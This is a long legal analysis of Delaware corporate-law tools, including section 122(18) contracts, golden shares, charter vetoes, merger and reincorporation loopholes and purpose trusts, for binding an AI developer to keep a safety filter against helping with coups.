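Supporters of the amendment said the *Moelis* ruling threatened hundreds of existing stockholder agreements and Delaware's reputation as the leader in corporate law, according to the law review article *Soap Opera Summer* (2024). Investors in young companies often ask for consent rights, and many lawyers had assumed these could properly be put in a contract. Hamermesh supported the amendment in *Letter in support of the proposed amendments to § 122 DGCL*, saying it would confirm a company's power to grant stockholders significant governance rights.

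More than 50 law professors opposed the amendment in *Letter in Opposition to the Proposed Amendment to the DGCL* (Sanga, Rauterberg and Talley, 2024), objecting that it would let boards "unilaterally contract away their powers without any shareholder input". They argued that the Moelis agreement was far from typical, especially for a public company, and that investors had relied on section 141(a). The amendment also allowed parties to send disputes to arbitration or to courts outside Delaware. The professors wanted the legislature to wait for the Delaware Supreme Court to rule.

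Some judges were uneasy about the proposals too. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who leads the Court of Chancery, wrote to the state bar about them in April 2024 (Cooley PubCo, 2024). Laster defended his ruling in a LinkedIn post, *The Apotheosis Of A Footnote*. He accepted that his way of separating governance arrangements from commercial contracts was new, but said the amendment would enact a test no court had ever used.

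The professors' main objection is that section 122(18) lets a board bind the company without a stockholder vote, which is also what makes it attractive for a safeguard. A board worried about coups can act this month, without persuading investors who may prefer the $2 billion. However, a board could just as easily promise a large investor that the company will never add a filter without the investor's consent, and a later board that wanted one would be bound by that promise. The section's supporters were probably right that companies needed certainty about the contracts they had already signed. But the professors' preference for a stockholder vote has some force when a promise is meant to outlast several boards, because investors who approved a restriction will find it harder to call it an abuse.

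### When fiduciary duty defeats a promise

A company can have the power to make a promise even if its directors breach their duties by making it. Delaware courts sometimes refuse to enforce such a promise, particularly if the other party knowingly took part in the breach. The usual authorities are three Delaware Supreme Court decisions, all of which arose from takeovers.

*Paramount v. QVC* (1994) arose after Paramount's board agreed to sell the company to Viacom. The board promised not to look for other buyers, with narrow exceptions, and to pay Viacom $100 million if the deal failed in certain ways. It also gave Viacom an option to buy almost 20% of Paramount's stock. QVC then offered more for the company. The court held that directors who sell control of a company must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders, and that Viacom could not enforce terms that prevented them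 from doing so.

Under this reasoning, a court might refuse to enforce a covenant that restricts who may buy the example company. If one bidder offers $10 billion more than another but plans to remove the filter, stockholders will argue that the covenant cannot stop the directors from taking the higher offer. A court is much more likely to enforce a promise about how the company runs its models from day to day. *QVC* does not allow directors to drop a contract just because it has become expensive.

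In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), a board tried to bind its successors. Quickturn faced a hostile bidder that planned to replace the directors. The company had a poison pill, a defence that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. The directors changed the pill so that a newly elected board would have to wait six months before cancelling it to sell to the bidder. The court struck down the change under section 141(a) because it deprived the new directors of part of their power to manage the company.

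Under *Quickturn*, today's directors cannot pass a resolution that forbids future directors to change or remove the filter. They probably also cannot bind future directors through a contract with a friendly agent who gives nothing in return, since the legislature's summary describes Quickturn's pill in much the same terms. New directors must still honour the company's leases and loans, and there is a good argument that they must also honour a covenant if the company received something in return for it.

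The third case, *Omnicare v. NCS* (2003), was decided three to two. NCS Healthcare, which was close to insolvency, had agreed to merge with Genesis. Its board promised to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if the board changed its mind, and two stockholders with a majority of the votes had committed to approve it, so the merger was already certain to pass when Omnicare offered much more. The majority held that the board needed a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets directors leave an agreement when their duties require it. National Law Review's *Professor Bainbridge Queries Whether SB 313 Eviscerates Omnicare* reports that a scholar has asked whether section 122(18) undoes this rule. The legislature's summary suggests that it does not, since the section leaves fiduciary duties and the courts' power to enforce them intact.

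A fiduciary out would defeat a covenant to keep the filter, because the directors could escape the covenant just by concluding that their duty to stockholders required them to accept the $2 billion. *Omnicare* concerned a merger that stockholders could no longer stop, and it does not require a fiduciary out in ordinary contracts. The example company should therefore leave the clause out of its promise about the filter. If the company needs a fiduciary out at all, it should limit the clause to terms that affect a sale of the company.

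The business judgment rule should protect disinterested directors who sign the covenant when no takeover threatens, after discussing how it might win customers or reassure regulators. A court will probably treat the covenant as a takeover defence, and examine it much more closely, if they sign it a week after a hostile bid.

### Two drafts for the example company

Suppose the example company chooses a nonprofit safety body as its outside holder. The "Filter Test" in both drafts requires a model to refuse at least 99% of a secret set of requests for help with an unlawful seizure of power. As a contract under section 122(18), the promise might read:

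> For ten years, the Company will not release or transfer any model that fails the Filter Test unless the Safety Body consents in writing, and will ensure that its affiliates do not. The Safety Body has paid for one share and will test the filter every quarter. It may seek an injunction, and this promise continues even if it no longer owns the share.

The charter version attaches the veto to a golden share, which has little or no economic value but carries a veto over named acts:

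> For ten years, the Corporation may not release or transfer any model that fails the Filter Test, or permit an affiliate to do so, without the consent of the holder of the Safety Share. No amendment of this article takes effect without that holder's consent.

The contract is easier to adopt because the board can approve it alone. The charter version needs a stockholder vote, unless the charter already allows the board to issue preferred stock with such rights.

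A determined board of seven could not rewrite the contract without the safety body's consent, but it could breach the contract. If a court awarded only the body's own loss of $10 million, the company would still be $1.99 billion better off. The contract would therefore stop the board only if the body found out in time and a judge granted an injunction. The directors could also argue that the covenant breached their predecessors' duties, or try to defeat it with a charter amendment. The charter version blocks most of these options, because the directors have no authority to release the unfiltered model and breach no duty to stockholders by respecting a limit on their own power. They could still try to move the company to another state, or dispute whether a model fails the test.

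If a buyer acquires all the company's stock, both promises remain in place at first, because the company that made them still exists. A merger is a greater threat to the charter version, because it can replace the whole charter. Someone who buys only the model has signed neither document. Both drafts let the safety body object before the sale, but they give it no clear right against the buyer afterwards.

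In a bankruptcy, the company could probably reject the contract, leaving the safety body with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. The company could not reject its charter in the same way, but a charter binds only the company that has it, so anyone who bought the model out of bankruptcy would be free of the restriction.

Neither draft protects the filter if the safety body agrees to its removal. The body can consent with a single signature, and neither draft stops it from charging for that consent.

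## What can a charter veto or golden share block?

A charter veto blocks only the acts the charter names. A board that cannot lawfully remove a safety filter may still be free to stop maintaining it, so the veto's wording matters as much as its validity.

### How a charter creates a veto

Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a charter require a larger vote for any corporate action than the statute does. That vote can be of all the stock, one class of stock, or the directors. A charter can also create a class of stock with its own powers. To make a golden share, the company creates a class with only one share, gives it no dividends and no vote in electing directors, and lists in the charter the acts that need its holder's consent.

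A supermajority rule alone gives the filter little protection. If the charter required 80% of the votes to release a model without the filter, holders of just over 20% could block the release, but they would give up their share of the $2 billion by doing so. A golden share gives the veto to someone who need not have a stake in that money.

The stockholders might try to amend the charter and then release the model, but two rules in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* make this harder. Section 242(b)(4) lets them change a supermajority term only by the same supermajority, so a bare majority cannot repeal the 80% rule. Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights, even if its shares normally carry no vote. If the class is a single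 share, its holder can defeat such an amendment alone.

The class vote covers fewer charter amendments than it seems to. In 2022 Fox Corporation amended its charter to shield officers from damages for careless decisions. Its Class B stockholders approved the change, but holders of the mostly non-voting Class A stock argued that they should have had a separate vote because they were losing a right to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, holding that the amendment did not affect any power, preference or special right of the Class A stock. A drafter should therefore put the veto, the definition of the Filter Test and the ban on amending either of them among the golden share's own terms. If the definition is elsewhere in the charter, the stockholders could lower the pass mark from 99% to 50% and argue that the holder's veto had not changed.

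The company might also create more golden shares and issue them to friends who would outvote the original holder. A class normally votes on any increase in its authorised number of shares, but a charter can remove that vote in advance. Delaware has relaxed the voting rules for classes listed on a stock exchange, and amended them again with effect from August 2026 after a lawsuit that Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* describes. The relaxation does not cover unlisted golden shares. The company's charter should fix the class at one share, omit any clause that lets the other stockholders increase it, and cover mergers.

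### What counts as removing a safeguard?

Vetoes suit dated, documented events, such as a merger or an issue of shares. A filter, by contrast, needs constant upkeep because users find new ways of phrasing forbidden requests, and staff have to retrain it to catch them. If the example company moves most of those staff to other work, the filter may be nearly useless within a year, even though nobody decided to remove it and the veto holder never had a proposal to refuse.

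| What the board does | Would a veto over "removing the filter" stop it? | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold for blocking a request | Doubtful, since the filter still runs | The model must pass the Filter Test |
| Cuts the staff who update the filter | No | Each pass expires after 90 days, and the company must then stop offering the model |
| Releases a new model that never had the filter | Probably not, since it removed nothing | The test covers every model that the company or an affiliate offers |
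| Gives one customer an unfiltered version | Perhaps | The test covers each version separately |
| Publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), so that users can strip out the filter | Probably not | Any transfer of the weights needs consent |

The expiry date deals with neglect by tying it to an act the charter forbids, which is selling a model after its last pass has expired. The holder does not have to prove why the filter got worse.

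A charter does not have to contain the test questions, which would soon be out of date and would no longer be secret if it did. Section 102(d) lets most charter terms depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the terms. The safety body can therefore update the questions without a charter amendment. But the section also allows the company itself to make the decision, so a carelessly drafted charter could let the board decide whether the test has been passed.

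A company can manipulate even a numerical test. Suppose the test consists of 500 requests that a model should refuse, and the model passes if it complies with no more than five. A model that refuses only 98% of such requests would comply with ten on average, but it would still pass about one time in fifteen by luck. If the company could resubmit the same model ten times, with new requests each time, it would have nearly an even chance of passing at least once. The charter should limit retests or combine their results.

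A broader clause, such as a ban on "materially weakening any safeguard", would cover workarounds that nobody had foreseen. But it would also invite a lawsuit over the word "materially" and might require the holder's consent for routine repairs. It is probably better to set a precise test for the one or two safeguards that matter most, and to require the developer to give the holder 60 days' notice of each release so the holder can go to court before customers have copied the model.

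### What duties does the holder owe?

An ordinary golden share leaves its holder fairly free. Stockholders can generally vote in their own interest, and only a controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the others. Under rules that Delaware adopted in 2025, which appear in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, there are three ways to be a controlling stockholder:

- owning or controlling a majority of the votes for directors, or for directors who hold a majority of the board's votes
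- having the right to choose nominees who make up such a majority of the board
- holding at least a third of the voting power together with managerial authority that amounts to the same control.

A holder whose only power is a veto over one filter meets none of these conditions, so it could probably sell its consent for cash without breaching any duty to the company's stockholders.

If the charter instead makes the outsider the decision-maker in place of the board, the outsider would probably owe duties of care and loyalty much like a director's. Section 141(a) transfers the board's "powers and duties" together, to the extent that the charter provides. Section 102(b)(7) supports that reading, because it lets a charter protect such a person from damages for carelessness, which would be pointless if the person owed no duty. The protection cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal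 benefit, so an outsider who took a bribe to release the filter could face a claim.

But these duties are owed to the company and its stockholders, who would gain $2 billion from the release. An outsider who refused the release might have to explain how that served them. For this filter, it seems safer to write the veto as a power of the share and use other means to stop the holder from selling it.

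### A veto or a seat on the board?

The charter could instead let the safety body appoint a director. Section 141(d) allows one class of stock to elect one or more directors, and section 141(k) lets only that class remove them without cause. An appointed director would see budgets and internal test results and could object when the company cut the filter's staff, while a holder with only a veto might learn of the cut from news reports.

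But one director out of seven can lose every vote. The charter can solve this by requiring all seven to approve the release of a model that fails the Filter Test, which gives the appointed director a veto. It can also give that director extra votes, but a director with a majority of the board's votes would run the whole company, and the safety body would then count as a controlling stockholder. An appointed director also owes the company the usual duties, so the other six will press the argument about the $2 billion. The example company could give the safety body both a seat, which is better for finding out what is happening, and a share, which is better for refusing consent.

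### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters has had a private golden share since it first sold stock to the public in 1984. Its owners wanted to preserve principles of independence that dated from 1941. According to Thomson Reuters, they formed a separate company to hold a Founders Share, which carried the power to limit any one stockholder to 15% and to veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. The company's directors, known as trustees, had to use these powers to uphold the principles.

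The serious test came in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined group, far above the 15% limit. The trustees agreed to the deal, and in return Woodbridge committed to using its votes to support the principles. The Founders Share Company approved Woodbridge's holding for as long as the Thomson family controlled Woodbridge. The purchase closed on 17 April 2008, according to a Thomson Reuters securities filing.

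The trustees agreed to waive the ownership limit but not the principles, which the combined group adopted along with a new Founders Share. They gave up a rule against any dominant owner in return for a promise from one particular owner. That may have been sensible, but Reuters' independence now depends more on the Thomson family. The example company could similarly let a buyer take control only if the buyer first agreed to keep the filter.

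The Founders Share Company is still active, and in January 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that Stephen Toope would become its chairman. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, the Founders Share Company has 14 to 18 trustees, who receive reports from management and meet at least twice a year. Meeting that often may be enough to protect a newspaper's long-term independence, but an AI developer could release several models between meetings.

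### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the US government received a golden share in U.S. Steel, a Delaware company, as a condition of its sale to Nippon Steel for nearly $15 billion. The company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories, reincorporate abroad, or transfer production or jobs out of the country, according to a list that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted online (Fortune, 2025). S&P Global reports that the government can also appoint one independent director.

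The charter, as quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which contradicts this wording.

The government soon used the share. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use his power under the share to stop this, and the company dropped the plan. On 20 November, in a letter in the Federal Register, Trump made William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, his designee. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) explains that Kimmitt can now veto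 the listed acts. *Trump makes golden share appointments to U.S. Steel* (Miller, 2025) states that the president had "officially invoked" the share, although the letter appointed people and did not veto anything.

Granite City closely resembles the case of a filter left running without staff, since U.S. Steel proposed to idle the plant without formally closing it. The company backed down without a court ruling on whether the charter covered idling. A company has many reasons to avoid a fight with the federal government, so a small nonprofit making the same threat would probably have needed a ruling. But a government would be a poor holder of the example company's veto, since it might itself want the filter removed.

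### European limits on state golden shares

European governments kept many golden shares when they privatised state companies. The European Commission challenged them as restrictions on the free movement of capital between countries, and the EU Court of Justice struck down most of those it examined. The cases were about the powers themselves, whether or not a government had used them.

*Commission v France* (2002) concerned the French government's powers to refuse large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and oppose sales of important subsidiaries. The court accepted that a state may protect its oil supply, but it rejected these powers because investors could not tell when the government would use them. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), the British government's share in the airport operator BAA limited holdings of voting stock to 15% and required consent to the sale of certain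 airports. The court ruled against Britain, rejecting its argument that these restrictions were ordinary company law.

Belgium won its case in 2002. Its shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose transfers of pipelines and other strategic assets, but only to protect the energy supply. The minister had to act within a short deadline and give reasons that a court could review. An EU government's veto over an AI safeguard would have the best chance of being upheld if it had similar limits. The rulings concern powers that states create for themselves, so they would not normally affect a share that an independent safety body holds.

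### What benefit status adds

If the example company became a PBC and named preventing unlawful seizures of power as its public benefit, its directors could more easily defend giving up the $2 billion, but they would not have to keep the filter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe members of the public no duty based on the public's interest in that benefit. The company would have to report its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but it would have to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws required it.

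Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock. In a private developer worth $100 billion, that means a $2 billion stake. Delaware's attorney general also oversees OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls its for-profit business. PBC status alone would not have given her that role. She said OpenAI had committed to a structure that requires "primacy for safety and security", and she promised to hold it to its responsibilities (Delaware News, 2025).

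Since 2020, a company has by default needed only a simple majority vote to give up PBC status. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020) explains that the same default applies to a merger into a company without that status, and that a charter can require a greater vote for either. A company can therefore restore the old two-thirds rule in its charter, and section 242(b)(4) would then protect that rule from repeal by a smaller vote.

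Even a two-thirds vote requirement may not be much of an obstacle. Elon Musk's company xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status that The Decoder reported would require it to publish a yearly report and have an outsider assess its social impact. It gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays CNBC's reporting on state filings. The public learned of the change only the following year. Under the Nevada rule, as given by FindLaw, a company can drop the status only by a "minimum status vote", which the Nevada Revised Statutes define as at least two-thirds of the votes of every class or series, including stock that normally has no vote. If xAI followed that rule, it met a stricter requirement than Delaware's default, presumably because its investors were willing to give up the status. Instead of relying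 on a shareholder vote, the example company could add giving up PBC status to the acts that need the safety body's consent.

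## Can a merger or a move to another state remove the veto?

A merger or a move to another state can remove the veto if the charter protects it only against amendment. Either lets a company discard its whole charter without amending it, and Delaware's courts have allowed this where the charter did not clearly forbid it.

### Independent legal significance

Delaware's corporation statute often lets a company reach the same result in several ways, each with its own voting rule. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, an act that is valid under one section need not meet the conditions of another, even if both have the same effect. *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) quotes a judge who called the doctrine "a bedrock of Delaware corporate law".

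The example company could use the doctrine against its golden share. The section on amendments gives the share a class vote, but the section on mergers does not. The seven directors could therefore set up a shell (a subsidiary with no business) whose charter contains no golden share, and merge the company into it. The old charter would lapse, and the shell would take over the models, staff and contracts. It could adopt the old company's name the same day.

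Under the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, a merger normally needs approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The merger agreement can convert any share into cash, so the safety body might be paid one dollar for the share that carries its veto. It would probably have some warning, because every stockholder, voting or not, must get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting to vote on the merger. But a majority can often act by written consent without a meeting, so the charter should require notice in that case too.

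### Warner, Avatex and Vague

Three disputes over preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for dividends and in a liquidation, show how much depends on the wording.

In 1989, after buying about half of Warner Communications, Time planned to acquire the rest through a merger. BHC, which Chris-Craft Industries controlled, held a class of Warner preferred stock. The merger would replace that stock with preferred stock in Time. Warner's charter required two-thirds of the class to approve any harmful amendment, or any act that would "alter or change" the class's rights to its detriment. For the purposes of the case, Warner and Time conceded that the exchange would harm BHC.

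In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries*, Chancellor William Allen still held that BHC had no vote. He reasoned that the harm came from the conversion of BHC's stock in the merger, not from any change to Warner's charter. Another part of the charter gave the class a vote on mergers only in narrow circumstances, so its drafters had evidently not meant to let BHC veto every harmful merger.

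Avatex tried a plan much closer to the example company's. It was in financial trouble, and holders of its preferred stock claimed that all its remaining value belonged to them. In April 1998 it created a shell company called Xetava, and the next day it announced that Avatex would merge into Xetava. The preferred stockholders would lose their special rights and receive about 73% of Xetava's common stock.

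In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), Avatex's charter required two-thirds of a class of its stockholders to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and found that the class had no right to vote. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in an opinion by Chief Justice Veasey.

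Avatex had argued that the clause applied only if Avatex survived a merger and the merger agreement amended its charter. Veasey rejected this argument because the clause also included the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, the old companies all disappear into a new one, leaving no charter to amend, so the word would have had no effect on Avatex's reading. Veasey concluded that the drafters must have meant to cover transactions that eliminate the charter, and that eliminating it was a "repeal". Because the clause expressly covered repeal by merger, he treated the loss of the charter as a cause of the harm, along with the conversion of the stock.

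The phrase that won in Avatex leaves a gap. The stockholders accepted that they would have no vote if a merger cashed them out or gave them the same security in a new company. This gap matters more for a golden share than for an investment, because an investor may be content with a fair price, but a safety body that is cashed out loses its veto, which was the only purpose of its share.

In the third case, the company chose the direction of the merger to suit its charter. Juniper Financial, a credit card business, needed $50 million in 2002, and only its controlling stockholder, the Canadian bank CIBC, would provide it. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, held junior preferred stock. The charter gave holders of that stock a vote before Juniper could issue stock ranking above theirs, materially harm their rights, or merge "into" most other companies.

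In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Vice Chancellor Noble writes that Juniper first considered amending its charter, but realised that the junior holders could block the change. It instead created a subsidiary and merged it into Juniper, which survived with a rewritten charter. The junior holders' claim in a liquidation fell from about $115 million to $15 million, and the whole financing would cut their share of the company's equity from about 29% to 7%.

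Benchmark asked the court to stop the merger and lost, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2003. Business Law Today attributes the result to the charter's lack of a phrase such as "including by merger or otherwise". Another weakness in the charter was that CIBC could waive several of the junior holders' votes on its own.

| Case | Protection in the charter | What the company did | Did the class get a vote? |
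|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (1989) | Against harmful amendments and changes to its rights | Replaced the stock in a merger | No |
| *Avatex* (1998) | The same kind of protection, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Merged into a shell with a different charter | Yes |
| *Vague* (2002) | Against harmful changes, and against merging "into" another company | Merged a shell into itself | No |

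The argument for the rule in *Warner* and *Vague* is that investors can read a charter before they buy, and that a court which implied extra vetoes could let a small class block transactions nobody had agreed to let it block. The rulings can still look like rewards for trickery, since each company did by merger what it might not have been able to do by amendment. Veasey left open whether the Avatex merger was inequitable even if the charter allowed it. Delaware's courts sometimes stop a lawful act on that ground, but a safety body would be unwise to rely on it when a few more words in the charter would settle the matter.

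### A clause for the example company

The example company could add these terms to its golden share:

> Without the written consent of the holder of the Safety Share, the Corporation may not:
>
> (a) amend, repeal or avoid this article, or convert or cancel the Safety Share, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, and whether or not the Corporation survives; or
>
> (b) merge or consolidate with or into any company, or convert into any other entity, unless this article is in the charter of the resulting company and the holder receives a share in it with the same rights.
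>
> Payment for the Safety Share does not replace consent, and no other stockholder may waive this article.

The reference to converting or cancelling the share addresses *Warner*, where the court attributed the harm to the exchange of stock, not to the charter. "Whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" builds on the phrase that decided *Avatex*, and the term about payment closes the gap that *Avatex* left. "With or into" and the ban on waivers by other stockholders are there because of *Vague*.

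The exception in paragraph (b) lets the company restructure as long as the restriction still applies afterward. A clause giving the safety body a veto over all mergers would be shorter and harder to evade, but it would also let that body block deals unrelated to the filter, and investors would probably pay less for the company's stock.

The clause also has to cover transactions that normally need no stockholder vote. Under the Delaware Code, a company can reorganise beneath a new holding company without a stockholder vote unless its charter expressly requires one. The veto is fairly safe in such a reorganisation, because the holding company must issue equivalent shares and adopt the same charter terms, with a few exceptions such as the company's name. The operating company's documents must also preserve the old stockholders' approval rights. A veto that belongs to a share fits this rule better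 than one the charter gives to an outsider with no stock.

### Moving to Nevada or Texas

Reincorporation means moving a company's legal home to another state or country, whose corporate law then governs it. The usual method is now a conversion under section 266, in which the company remains the same legal person but stops being a Delaware corporation and becomes, for instance, a Nevada corporation or a partnership.

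JD Supra reports that a conversion once required every stockholder's approval, so the holder of a single golden share could have stopped it. Since August 2022, a conversion has needed approval from only a majority of the outstanding voting stock. For companies formed before 1 August 2022, section 266(k) applies charter limits on mergers to conversions too, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. A company formed since then has to mention conversions in its charter for the limits to cover them. Weiss notes that stockholders also have appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to value their shares, but a court would probably value a share with no dividends at almost nothing.

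The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, tested the new rule in 2024. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to amend certain terms, and its chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. According to Justia's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, a stockholder argued that a move to Nevada needed the same two-thirds vote because the new charter would be inconsistent with the protected terms. The Court of Chancery held that a simple majority was enough because converting to a Nevada corporation is not an amendment. If the chief executive voted in favour, the move would need only about 2% of the remaining votes, compared with about 35% under a two-thirds rule. Morris James reports that nobody appealed and the company moved.

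McCarter &amp; English's *Chancery Holds Proposed Conversion from Delaware Corporation to Nevada Corporation Requires Only* reports that the court wanted "clear, express language" before it would extend a voting rule from one section of the statute to another. The words "or otherwise" might cover a conversion, but there is no downside to adding the word "conversion".

A claim that the directors breached their fiduciary duties is unlikely to stop a move that the charter does not block. TripAdvisor and its parent company decided to leave Delaware for Nevada, nominally because Nevada offers directors and officers greater protection, according to Holland & Knight's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025). Minority stockholders objected that this would mainly benefit the controlling stockholder and the directors. In 2024 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim for damages under its strictest standard, which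 requires insiders to prove that a deal was entirely fair. The court still declined to stop the move, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Declines to Enjoin Corporation’s Move to Nevada* (2024).

In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling on fairness in *Maffei v. Palkon*. It applied the business judgment rule because insiders stood to gain only a possible reduction in future liability. Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* notes that a company moving to avoid pending or threatened litigation may still face the stricter standard. National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Business Judgment Governs Decision to Reincorporate* adds that the ruling assumes no specific transaction was under consideration.

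The safety body could try to use both limits if the company moved a month before a planned sale of the unfiltered model, or after the body had threatened to sue. But the stricter standard protects stockholders from insiders who take something for themselves. If every stockholder shares in the $2 billion, there may be no such conflict of interest.

After a move, the veto survives only if the new charter contains it. Nevada and Texas both let companies create classes of stock with special voting rights, and both generally give a class a separate vote on amendments that harm those rights. Even an exact copy of the veto would be less predictable, because courts in those states have decided far fewer disputes about whether a class vote extends to a merger. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the shares, for stockholders who sue on the company's behalf.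 At such a company, a safety body with one share would have to show that it was suing over its own right of consent and not the company's rights.

A developer has good reason to use a contract as well as a charter veto, because the contract is more likely to survive a move to another state. Under the Delaware Code, a conversion does not affect obligations the company already had. If the example company had also promised the safety body by contract to keep the filter, that promise would still bind it in Nevada even if the charter veto did not.

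### Exits that leave the charter alone

The company can also keep its charter, including the golden share, and transfer the model to someone else. The draft in the earlier section bans transfers of any model that fails the Filter Test. But a model could pass the test with its filter in place on the day of the sale, and a buyer that never promised to keep it could remove the filter the next day.

| Exit | Approval that Delaware normally requires | Covenant that would help |
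|---|---|---|
| Selling the model | The board, plus a majority of the voting stock if the sale covers substantially all the assets | No transfer of the weights unless the buyer first makes the same promise to the safety body |
| Licensing the model | Usually the board alone | The same, with the licence ending if any copy fails the test |
| Moving it to a wholly owned subsidiary | The board alone | The subsidiary first adopts the same veto, and the company may not sell the subsidiary without consent |
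| Pledging it to a lender, who later forecloses | The board, often with no stockholder vote on the later sale | No pledge unless the lender accepts the restriction |
| Letting the staff leave for an affiliate or a buyer | None | The company may not waive its rights over trade secrets or help anyone rebuild the model |

The stockholder vote on asset sales is a weak check because the stockholders also want the $2 billion, and many sales do not require a vote. In 2004 the Court of Chancery let the newspaper group Hollinger International sell London's Telegraph newspapers without a vote, although the papers made up roughly half of its value. A developer with several models might likewise sell one of them without a vote. Foreclosure can also avoid the vote. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2023 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* describes a change under which some sales of pledged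 assets need no stockholder approval.

Courts sometimes acknowledge that two different transactions have the same result. In a 2026 case over an asset sale, which Go Syfert excerpts, the Court of Chancery recognised that the sale resembled a merger and found this consistent with the doctrine of independent legal significance. The safety body could cite that remark, but a covenant that names asset sales would be much better.

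Of the ways to escape the veto, moving staff to another company is the hardest to prevent. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued to exist under its old charter. A developer cannot forbid its engineers to resign, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Trade secret law can stop them from taking the weights or the code, but not from using their general skill to build a similar model without the filter.

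### The day after closing

If a buyer acquires all of the company's stock except the golden share, it can replace all seven directors that day. But under a well-drafted charter, the new board still needs the safety body's consent to release an unfiltered model.

The buyer, however, has promised nothing. A subsidiary's charter does not bind its parent, and the subsidiary cannot stop the parent from building its own unfiltered model. The buyer could transfer the engineers, move customers to its own product and let the filtered model fall out of use, leaving the veto legally valid but with almost no practical effect.

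A friendly buyer can start working around the veto before the purchase closes. The existing board might license the model to the buyer, unless a covenant forbids this, or make the purchase conditional on the safety body giving up its share. To keep its share, the body would then have to refuse while every stockholder waited to be paid. A hostile buyer doesn't have the existing board's help, but it can do most of the same things once it has elected a new board.

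The charter could bind a buyer by requiring the safety body's consent to any change of control and obliging the body to consent once the buyer signs the promise directly. The Reuters trustees made a similar bargain with Woodbridge. The promise should cover the buyer's other companies and any model they build with the developer's weights, code or data. This condition is easier to impose on a merger, which the company itself must sign, than on a purchase of shares from individual stockholders. Delaware lets a charter restrict the transfer of shares, but a new restriction binds existing shares only if their holders agree or vote for it, so the company should adopt the restriction before it sells much stock.

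Even after signing, a buyer may keep disputing the terms, as Ben & Jerry's found after its sale to Unilever. The safety body would need enough money for a long dispute with an owner that controls the company's budget, its records and the staff who run the test.

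## Who can hold a veto without selling it?

The choice of holder matters as much as the wording of the veto, because the holder can always give the veto up. Investors and governments make poor holders, since both might want the filter gone. A nonprofit safety body is a better choice, but its board can usually change its mission. If money is short, the board might also persuade itself that a $500 million grant in exchange for the veto would prevent more coups than keeping one filter. A purpose trust, which is run for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, can leave its trustees with no legitimate use for such a payment.

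The trustees of a trust own its property but must use it according to the trust's founding document, called the deed. The person who sets up the trust is the trustor. Here the trustees would own the example company's golden share and exercise its veto.

### Why courts distrusted trusts without beneficiaries

A trust set up for a purpose rather than for people has no beneficiaries who can sue trustees for misbehaving. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a will left property to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved. The English court held that the trust failed because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". The rule did not defeat charitable trusts because the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf.

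*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) was closer to the example company's problem. The trust held shares in the company that owned The Observer, a London newspaper, and one of its purposes was to preserve the independence and integrity of newspapers. The judge held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were too vague. A trust "to keep AI safe" would be open to the same objection about vagueness, even in a state that has dealt with the enforcement problem.

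### What section 3556 allows

Delaware lets the deed of a trust without beneficiaries name an enforcer who can sue. Section 3556 of the state's trust statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows such a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment." The Court of Chancery appoints an enforcer if the deed names nobody, or if the last enforcer can no longer serve. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) reports that these trusts have become more popular, particularly for keeping a business under long-term stewardship.

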